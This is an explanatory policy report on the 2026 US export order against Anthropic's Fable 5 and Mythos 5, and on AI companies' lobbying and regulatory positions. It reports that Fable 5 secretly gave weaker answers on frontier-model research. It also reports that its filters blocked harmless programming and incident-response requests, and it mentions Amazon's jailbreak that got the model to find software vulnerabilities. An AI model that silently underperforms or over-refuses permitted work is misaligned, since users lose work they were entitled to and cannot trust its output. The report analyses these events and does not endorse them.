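In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export law to a company's finished AI models, apparently for the first time. It ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone in response. Anthropic, one of its customers and about 100 cybersecurity specialists objected to the order. OpenAI accepted a milder limit on its own next model but complained about it. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and resells Claude, seems to have helped prompt the order against Anthropic.

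### How one letter shut off two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that block risky requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the filters, that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities.

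Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's models with senior officials, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. The government may have asked for Amazon's opinion, so Amazon did not necessarily want the models restricted. A shutdown would cost Amazon money as a shareholder in Anthropic and a reseller of its models, though Amazon also sells competing models.

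Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* gives conflicting accounts of what happened next. Officials said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A person familiar with Anthropic's position said the company got 90 minutes' notice and no earlier warning of a national security threat. According to Insider.gr's *Amazon*, David Sacks wrote that officials acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

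The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the order on the evening of Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. It did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

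Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It argued that requiring every developer to recall a model for so narrow a flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. These are Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, but Anthropic said they had never raised this with the company.

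Some supporters of export controls on AI models thought the order went too far. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

### What ended the order

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 blocked, according to *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (Gold, 2026). He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June.

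| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The general public, with a stricter filter | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Anthropic had trained a new filter, which the company says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests in ordinary programming more often, and Fable 5 users who trigger it get an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead.

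Anthropic also made promises about future models. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. Anthropic's cooperation since June is therefore weak evidence of which rules it would choose freely.

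### Who paid for the interruption

Anthropic probably lost little revenue from the shutdown. It was taking in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, or $1.6 billion over 18 days, but its other models stayed available and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Its revenue from July to September was about $16.7 billion, more than in the previous six months. The risk of another shutdown was a bigger problem, because Anthropic has almost $900 billion of purchases and leases to pay for.

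Some customers had more to lose. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software developers work in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its product (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Business Today, 2026). A company seeking an injunction has to describe its losses that way, and Legion could have used the model for three days at most. But a small company whose engineers are all abroad could hardly have kept using Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

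Other downstream firms faced a compliance problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company might have to control its employees' own use of a restricted model and also any internal tools and automated agents that send requests to it. A foreign contractor who uses one of those tools could cause an unlicensed export without knowing it.

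About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it took a tool away from defenders while the Chinese developer Zhipu offered its GLM-5.2 model (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian software company Indusface, said the shutdown had broken the assumption that the best technology "stays available to anyone who licenses it" (Business Standard, *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*).

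A shutdown like this gives downstream firms a reason to keep a second model ready. Suppose a firm would lose $100,000 a day without its main model, and keeping a replacement tested and connected costs $200,000 a year. An 18-day interruption would cost $1.8 million, so the replacement is worth having if the yearly chance of an interruption is above about 11%. An open-weight model makes a good replacement because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. The June order may therefore have helped open developers, including the Chinese ones that the US government was trying to hold back.

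### How voluntary is federal review before release?

The government already had a gentler procedure when it sent the June letter. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary process in which federal agencies could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release.

The government improvised at first. A US official reportedly said other developers were unlikely to face limits like Anthropic's. Two weeks later, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls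 on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Trade groups wanted a predictable process. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some leading AI companies, asked for a formal one in place of "a one-off license process". According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), industry representatives also said they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them, so companies may have disliked the arrangement more than their public statements suggest. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said the government had not prepared for such reviews or hired the experts to do them, and had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases".

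Anthropic's June commitments are the most detailed public account of what a developer might submit. For any model that clearly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards. It will also assign technical staff to work with them and provide computing power for government testing and research. After release, it will tell officials about serious jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.

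The White House's August framework kept submission voluntary and covers only the closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. Shortly beforehand, Forlini noted that it was unclear how the administration would enforce the framework. A developer that refuses to submit a model now knows that Commerce has used export law against a company that refused a request to withdraw one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for binding rules instead. In September, OpenAI called for common national testing. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the legal process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its later draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before blocking a release. Both companies are asking for more regulation than they now face, but also for protection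 from orders like the one in June.

Google and Meta have been less explicit. Google joined Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic in drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity, which could become part of the government's tests. Meta signed the July letter on open weights, which is vague about compulsory testing. The August framework would not cover an open-weight Llama model but could cover a closed Muse model with strong enough cyber capabilities. Most smaller developers are also outside the framework because their models are less capable. A small company that did build a frontier model would find a month's wait harder to survive than Google would, since it might have no other product to sell.

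### What a delay costs closed and open developers

A new model earns most of its money before a better one replaces it. In a hypothetical example, a closed developer expects its next model to add $5 million a day in profit for 200 days, until a competitor overtakes it. A 30-day review would use up 15% of that period and cost the developer $150 million. If it could sell during the review to vetted customers who account for a fifth of the profit, the cost would fall to $120 million.

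An open developer may earn much less from each model, perhaps $1 million a day from running it for customers, so the same 30-day delay would cost it $30 million. It also risks losing outside developers who would have built on the model and helped improve the next one.

Review before release prevents more harm when the model is open, because the developer can't repair copies that other people hold. Suppose testers would have found a fault that causes $2 million of damage per day once the model is released. If a closed developer takes 18 days to fix it, as Anthropic did with its filter, the damage is $36 million. If people keep using the faulty version of an open model for a year, the damage is $730 million, about 20 times as much.

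Most of that damage falls on other people, so an open developer may oppose the review anyway. It would also lose more by failing a review, because it can't just add a filter the way Anthropic did. Making the model itself safer could take months and might not work, so a 30-day review could delay its release by more than 30 days.

Based on these numbers, a government that could review only some models should start with the most capable open ones. The August framework does the opposite, which helps American open developers compete. Their models may not yet have been capable enough to worry officials, but the framework leaves open releases untested even though nobody can reverse them.

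### Why developers defend their own limits

Closed developers already decide who can use their models' most dangerous features. Anthropic kept the first Mythos model from the general public in April, and it gave Fable 5 filters so strict that many users complained. It also requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic said this policy has "real costs for us with customers".

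The government's June compromise, much like Anthropic's own policy, limited access to Mythos 5 to a selected group of organisations. But Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners and could add one whenever it liked, while Lutnick's list needed official approval. Altman objected to the same loss of control over who gets access.

In the four-part sum, a rule that matches a developer's existing limits adds almost nothing to C, the developer's compliance cost. It may increase R by making less careful rivals adopt the same limits, and it improves V if customers trust the product more. A rule that lets officials change the limits at short notice makes V worse, even if the limits are no stricter at first. A closed developer can therefore support mandatory safeguards but oppose an order that imposes nearly the same ones and lets officials change them quickly.

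Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale for jailbreaks that would preserve some of this control. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might not have issued the June order if they had used this scale.

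A common scale would be useful to governments too, since they have no agreed standard for when to act. But under the first test, a jailbreak scores lower as other models catch up, so better open-weight models would make it easier to justify releasing a closed one. Developers drafting the scale have an interest in that, and governments would need to check whether the overall danger had risen in the meantime.

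A developer's limits on its own model can also hurt its competitors. The newsletter aicentral reported in *Grounded* that Anthropic's Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers when it detected work on developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that develops open models, called the loss of access "appalling". Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to tell users when it restricts an answer, but kept the restriction. It may have wanted to prevent dangerous AI research, avoid helping rivals, or both. A law requiring such a restriction would protect Anthropic's lead in the same way and be harder for competitors to challenge.

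### When a closed model refuses to help

Limits on cyber capabilities also hinder defenders. Hugging Face, for example, said closed models refused to help it analyse the July break-in, so it used an open-weight model.

Anthropic's description of its filters explains how this can happen, although it isn't clear that Fable 5 was among the models that refused. An investigator looking for the fault an attacker used may ask much the same questions as someone planning an attack. The filters block these ambiguous requests, and many that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model, then added the stricter filter that ended the June order. Government pressure can therefore make a closed model less useful for defence.

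Giving known defenders a less restricted model, as Project Glasswing does, would solve part of this problem. But a company under attack can't wait days for approval, so it would have to apply before it knew it needed help. An open-weight model requires no approval, and a company can run it on its own machines without sending details of the break-in to a supplier. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, which gave it a reason to publicise the story, but any other victim would have had the same difficulty.

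This case explains why a security company might oppose both an open-weight restriction and a government order that makes closed models refuse more often. It doesn't show whether the limits are worth having, because nobody can count the attacks they prevented.

### Who wants rules against distillation

Distillation is another reason to control access, since a developer needs Claude's answers to train a model on them. Business Standard, citing other outlets, reported in its article on the shutdown that US officials worried foreign groups might copy the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model this way. If so, the June order may have been partly meant to prevent distillation.

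Closed developers lose sales to distilled models. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and expects to sell 500 trillion tokens. It has to charge $2 per million tokens above its running costs to recover the money. A competitor that nearly matches its quality for $100 million needs only 20 cents, so it can undercut the first developer and still make a profit. If this happens often enough, developers will have less reason to pay for the next frontier model.

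A chip seller supplies both companies and gains when cheap models increase the use of AI. But it shouldn't want unchecked distillation, because frontier developers are among its largest customers and might buy fewer chips if they could not recover their training costs. Application firms also benefit from cheap models, and some may want to train their own small models on a larger model's answers. They have good reason to fear being held liable for how the models they build on were trained. Cursor, for example, built its coding model on a Moonshot model and would have had no easy way to check how Moonshot had trained that model.

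Amodei wants action against large-scale distillation by Chinese developers, and the signatories of the July letter, including Nvidia and Replit, accept legal measures against unlawful copying, so the dispute is mostly about who should carry the burden. Stricter customer checks would fall on closed developers and the cloud companies that resell their models, while penalties for using a distilled model would fall on hosting firms and their customers. A ban on distillation would also override the terms set by open developers such as DeepSeek, whose R1 licence allows it.

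Any rule would need a way to prove that distillation took place. The White House alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, which Moonshot disputed. Fable 5 had been publicly available for about 18 days in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which is a short time for distillation but doesn't rule it out. If officials punish a company on disputed evidence, they would also hurt the American firms that use its model.

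### How far export law reaches

The June order rested on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

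Neither power clearly fits what Commerce did. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. Export law defines controlled technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter didn't name such an item. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally wasn't one.

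Legion argued that no existing category of export control covers models hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the court may never rule on that argument. The November rule on rented computing partly avoids the question by requiring a licence for the chips instead of the remote access.

Developers of open-weight models have a stronger legal defence. American export regulations generally don't apply to technology or software that is publicly available and can be freely passed on. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download can rely on this exemption, though a restrictive licence might let the government argue that it doesn't apply. The Commerce Department could try to remove the exemption for model weights, as it did for some encryption software in the 1990s. Khawam (2026), in *How Export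 Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right points. Chips are an obvious candidate, because people need them to run the weights.

The encryption rules also led to the main free-speech cases. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Developers could argue the same for weights, which researchers share and study. But a court might treat weights more like a machine, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way people read source code. Even source code gets weaker protection when the government regulates what it does rather than what it expresses.

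Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, when it required film censors to decide quickly, prove that a film was unprotected and go promptly to court. Lutnick's order had no end date, gave no reasons and involved no judge, so it would almost certainly have failed those requirements. Anthropic would have had trouble using this argument because it was selling access to a service and keeping the weights private. A company that wanted to publish its weights would have a better claim.

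## Which companies spend money to fight rules

Companies that would lose from a rule don't always spend money to fight it. Nvidia lobbies against export controls on its chips, while most application firms do little more than sign letters. Anthropic also spends heavily, often in favour of stricter rules. Meta has the largest lobbying budget, but that budget covers child safety and privacy as well as AI, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to fighting AI rules.

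### Why a few large companies organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why companies with a shared interest often fail to act on it. If lobbying defeats a rule, all the companies it would have hurt benefit, including those that paid nothing, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Olson argued that small groups overcome this problem more easily, especially when one member has so much at stake that it would gain even if it paid the full cost.

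Suppose a $2 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating a rule by 10 percentage points. A chip seller that would lose $100 million under the rule gains $10 million on average from the campaign, so it should fund the campaign even if no one else contributes. If the rule would instead cost a thousand application firms $100,000 each, they have just as much at stake in total, but each gains only $10,000 on average from the campaign. They would all profit by paying $2,000 each, but each would do better by letting the other 999 pay.

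Nvidia may have enough at stake to justify lobbying on its own. If the Chinese market is worth $50 billion a year, as Jensen Huang estimated, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of winning it back is worth $5 million a year in expected revenue, about what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025. AMD sells similar chips and would benefit from much of Nvidia's lobbying even if it did none of its own.

Frontier developers are also few and each has a lot at stake, so Olson's argument implies that they should organise easily if they want the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, disagreed over outside reviews in Massachusetts, and the money linked to them has gone to opposite sides in elections.

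Application firms resemble the thousand small companies. They made up most of the signatories of the July letter defending open models, but chip makers, cloud companies and model developers have most of the big lobbying budgets.

### How small firms get help

Trade associations make it cheaper for small firms to oppose rules. Olson noted that associations attract members by offering services that outsiders can't get, then spend part of the dues on lobbying. A start-up can therefore pay for a small share of a lobbyist it couldn't afford to hire on its own.

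However, the association may not lobby for what the start-up wants. Some experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) thought larger companies had more control over associations' decisions. One said that policymakers often defer to what looks like an industry consensus, which gives large companies a reason to speak through an association.

Investors can help pay for a campaign because they own parts of many small firms. In the example, a venture firm that owned 15% of each of 200 application firms would gain $300,000 from the campaign, 30 times what each of those firms would gain. Seven such investors could fund the whole campaign and still profit. Letters cost even less, so more than 200 start-ups could object to a ban on Chinese models within a week of Kimi K3's release.

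### What companies spend on federal lobbying

US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The big technology companies still spend the most, but their spending has hardly grown, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's has grown quickly.

| Company | 2025, $ million | 2026, $ million | Months of 2026 covered | Change in quarterly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 13.1 | January to June | 0% |
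| Amazon | 17.9 | 4.4 | January to March | −2% |
| Google | 13.1 | 6.5 | January to June | −1% |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 2.7 | April to June | +15% |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 4.8 | January to September | +32% |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 5.6 | January to September | +140% |
| OpenAI | about 3.0 | 3.8 | January to September | about +67% |

Most of the 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The 2026 totals combine Nvidia's first-quarter filing with quarterly figures from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The growth rates are rough because spending varies from quarter to quarter.

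Reported lobbying totals also differ. In *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, Munis (2026) gives Alphabet $4.13 million for the first quarter, including subsidiaries such as YouTube, while Axios gives Google $2.9 million. Infobae puts Nvidia's 2025 spending at $6 million. Nvidia uses an accounting method based on tax law, which can include state lobbying and appeals to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definitions in the federal lobbying law.

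Nvidia's biggest increase in lobbying spending came in 2025, when the total rose more than sevenfold from $640,000. That year it fought the diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act. Anthropic's spending kept rising in 2026. It spent $2.11 million from July to September, up from $1.01 million in the same months of 2025, according to Legilist, a site that lists lobbying filings.

These sums are tiny for the companies involved. Anthropic spent about as much on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 as it earned in an hour and ten minutes. So cost can't explain why a large developer stays out of a policy fight, though it could easily explain why a start-up does.

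Spending more on lobbying overall doesn't guarantee a win on a particular bill. When Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called it a massive lobbying win for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which supported the act, together spent more than five times as much as Nvidia on lobbying that year. Most of that money went to other subjects, so Nvidia may well have spent more on this bill.

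### What a lobbying filing leaves out

A company's lobbying filing lists the issues and bills it discussed and the institutions it contacted, but rarely includes its position. Anthropic's filing for the first quarter of 2026 (US Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2026) lists the diffusion rule, distillation and the AI OVERWATCH Act, an export control bill. Nvidia's filing for the same quarter (Nvidia, 2026) lists the same Act, along with the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act. The filings don't show that the two companies have opposed each other on chip controls for years.

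Companies also report one total for all their lobbying, not an amount for each bill. Meta's lobbyists discussed child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI between April and June. Anthropic listed military purchasing, the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon, so some of the growth in its spending came from defending its own contracts.

Four of the five lobbyists on Nvidia's filing had held federal posts, as had three of Anthropic's seven. The lobbying totals leave out gifts, such as the money Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pledged towards rebuilding the White House ballroom. They also leave out state lobbying by companies that use the federal definitions, although many of the safety laws have come from the states.

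### The rival campaigns in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI rules in the 2026 midterm elections. Both relied on super PACs, which can raise unlimited money from companies and individuals but can't give it to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of varied state laws | Stricter rules and more government oversight |
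| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million in 2025, by its own count | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Anthropic gave half the money Public First's super PAC raised.

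Leading the Future won a higher share of its races partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also concentrated on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. An Intercept analysis from just before the election found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

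Their most direct contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the architect of the state's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but Bores lost. Public First also backed Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws, and both won seats in the House.

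Leading the Future didn't always win agreement from the candidates it supported. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost in a state that President Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

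Winning a seat may still help opponents of regulation more than it helps supporters. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can block a bill. Public First has to help build a much larger coalition to pass one.

Meta set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites The New York Times. That is about two and a half times its federal lobbying budget for 2025. The $65 million was a planned budget, so it isn't directly comparable with what the other two networks spent. Focusing on state elections fits Meta's opposition to state AI laws.

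### Company money and executives' money

The roughly $40 million Anthropic gave to Public First was company money. Anthropic also has a separate committee, AnthroPAC, which can give money directly to candidates. Employees fund AnthroPAC voluntarily and can each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

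OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million of their own money to Leading the Future and another $25 million to President Trump's political committee. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a further $25 million but withdrew after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected. He had helped pay for a campaign against Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, which OpenAI had said it supported. OpenAI's support may still have been sincere, since Brockman can disagree with his company or dislike Bores for other reasons.

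Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025. By election day their political giving had reached $116 million, but most of it was meant to help Republicans, so it would be misleading to count it all as spending on AI rules. It would also be misleading to count all of the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the elections. Application firms account for little of the recorded spending. The search company Perplexity gave $100,000 to Leading the Future's network.

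### What each form of opposition costs

The table ranks forms of opposition from cheapest to most expensive for a typical large company. The order is approximate because a long lawsuit can cost more than a year of lobbying.

| Action | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a letter | Very little time, perhaps some criticism | Replit signed the July letter on open models |
| Filing a comment | Staff and lawyers' time | The Semiconductor Industry Association commented on chip controls |
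| Refusing to sign a voluntary code | Closer attention from regulators | Meta refused the EU's code of practice |
| Suing | Legal fees and worse relations with the government | xAI sued California over training-data disclosure |
| Lobbying | Often millions of dollars a year | Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act |
| Funding election campaigns | Tens of millions of dollars | Meta set aside $65 million for state elections |
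| Withdrawing a product | The sales and users it would have had | Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU in 2024 |

An expensive action is better evidence of a strong interest than a cheap one, but the company's size also matters. Legion LegalTech, a small company, sued the US government within two weeks of losing access to Fable 5, which was a bigger commitment for it than a few million dollars of lobbying is for Meta. Withdrawing Llama cost Meta less than it would have cost a developer that sells access, because Llama was free to download. Anthropic's shutdown in June doesn't count as opposition, because the company was obeying an order.

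Almost anyone can afford to file comments, so some fear that companies could swamp regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this with 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

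This is evidence against the idea that companies dominate through the comment process alone. But Tran and colleagues removed reports attached to comments, so their analysis would leave out a long technical study that a company submitted as an appendix. They also counted citations and did not measure whether regulators changed a rule in response. Companies that can call a senator's office may have less need to persuade an agency in writing.

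### What insiders say about industry influence

Wei and colleagues looked for industry influence that doesn't appear in public records. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and other organisations, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They counted this influence as regulatory capture only if it produced a policy against the public interest.

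In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. Most experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them doubted that rules would add much of a barrier when training a model costs billions of dollars.

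Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured, but *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

The interviews are early evidence, and they record the opinions of a small group of people outside the companies, who may agree with each other and still be wrong. They also took place before Leading the Future existed. At the time, only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel. Another expected them to become one, which happened in 2026.

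Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One report they cite, by Billy Perrigo in *TIME* in 2023, used European Commission records to show that OpenAI had asked EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. When the report appeared, Sam Altman was travelling the world calling for AI regulation. OpenAI made the request months before that tour, and a company can want licences for the most powerful models while opposing heavy duties on GPT-3. Still, the public heard only about the regulation OpenAI wanted until a journalist obtained the documents.

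OpenAI has also publicly supported contrasting rules. In 2026 it testified in favor of yearly audits in Illinois and, according to Munis, backed another bill there that would protect developers from liability for disasters causing more than $1 billion in property damage. That protection could save OpenAI far more than the small, predictable cost of an audit.

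## How well economic interest predicts a company's position

During the July 2026 dispute over open-weight models, Axios wrote that how a company makes money can help predict its position. A comparison of twelve companies and eight rules only partly supports this. Economic interest correctly predicts 30 of 38 clear positions, including all ten on export controls. It is much less reliable for companies that sell access to their own models, which account for all eight misses.

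### How to make the predictions

The prediction for each company depends on its business at the time and on three questions:

1. Does the rule limit sales of the product that earns most of the company's AI revenue, at home or abroad? If so, the company should oppose it.
2. If not, does the rule limit another company's product? The company should oppose the rule if that product is a complement and support it if the product is a substitute. It should also support a rule that keeps scarce chips from its competitors.
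3. If the rule only imposes duties, does the company already do most of what it requires, so that the extra cost is below 1% of revenue? If so, the company should support the rule. Otherwise it should oppose it.

A model counts as a substitute only if it is close enough to the frontier to take customers away. Every additional supplier counts as a complement for a firm that depends on other developers' models. SB 1047 and the EU code count as duties for closed developers but as limits on sales for open developers, because open developers can't monitor or secure the copies of their models that other people hold. An investor has the same interests as the companies it owns.

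The actual position has to come from the company or its chief executive and concern that particular rule, so trade group views and general calls for federal law don't count. Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act is among the weakest entries because it rests on a press report about private conversations.

### Predicted and actual positions

In the table, S means support and O means oppose. The first letter is the prediction and the second is what the company did, so S/O is a miss. M marks a mixed position, which counts as neither a hit nor a miss. An empty cell means there is no clear record.

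| Company | SB 1047 | EU code | State laws since 2025 | Massachusetts reviews | Limits on open weights | Diffusion rule | GAIN AI Act | Export controls on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | S/S | S/S | S/S | O/S | S/M | S/S | S/S | S/S |
| OpenAI | S/O | S/S | S/S | O/O | S/O | | | |
| Google | S/O | S/S | | O/O | S/O | | | |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | O/S | O/M | | | S/O | | | |
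| Mistral | | O/S | | | O/O | | | |
| Meta | O/O | O/O | | | O/O | | | O/O |
| Microsoft | | S/S | | | O/O | O/O | S/S | |
| Amazon | | S/S | | | O/O | | S/S | |
| Oracle | | | | | | O/O | | |
| Nvidia | | | | | O/O | O/O | O/O | |
| Replit | | | | | O/O | | | |
| Andreessen Horowitz | O/O | | | | O/O | | | |

The last column comes from submissions to the White House in March 2025, which Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analyse in *The People Have Spoken*. Meta wrote that export controls on open weights would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests". Anthropic recommended restrictions on "certain model weights". Anthropic doesn't sell weights, so such a control wouldn't harm it and might restrict its competitors.

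The table leaves out openness mandates, which no company has had to respond to, and the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was aimed at one company.

### Is 30 out of 38 a good result?

The 79% hit rate is weaker evidence than it seems because companies mostly agreed with one another on several of these rules. Someone who guessed that every company would side with the majority would have been right 31 times.

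| Kind of rule | Clear positions | Interest predicts correctly | Majority guess is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | 18 | 13 | 14 |
| Limits on open weights | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Export controls | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | 30 | 31 |

The majority guess has an unfair advantage because it requires already knowing the results. But it shows that most of the correct predictions on safety and open weights provide little evidence for the economic theory. The export-control results are better evidence because companies disagreed and their interests explain which side each took.

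The export-control results also have a weakness. The original prediction was that any company renting out computing would oppose chip controls, but the second question treats the GAIN AI Act differently because Microsoft and Amazon had supported it. Without that change, both companies would count as misses and the total would fall to 28.

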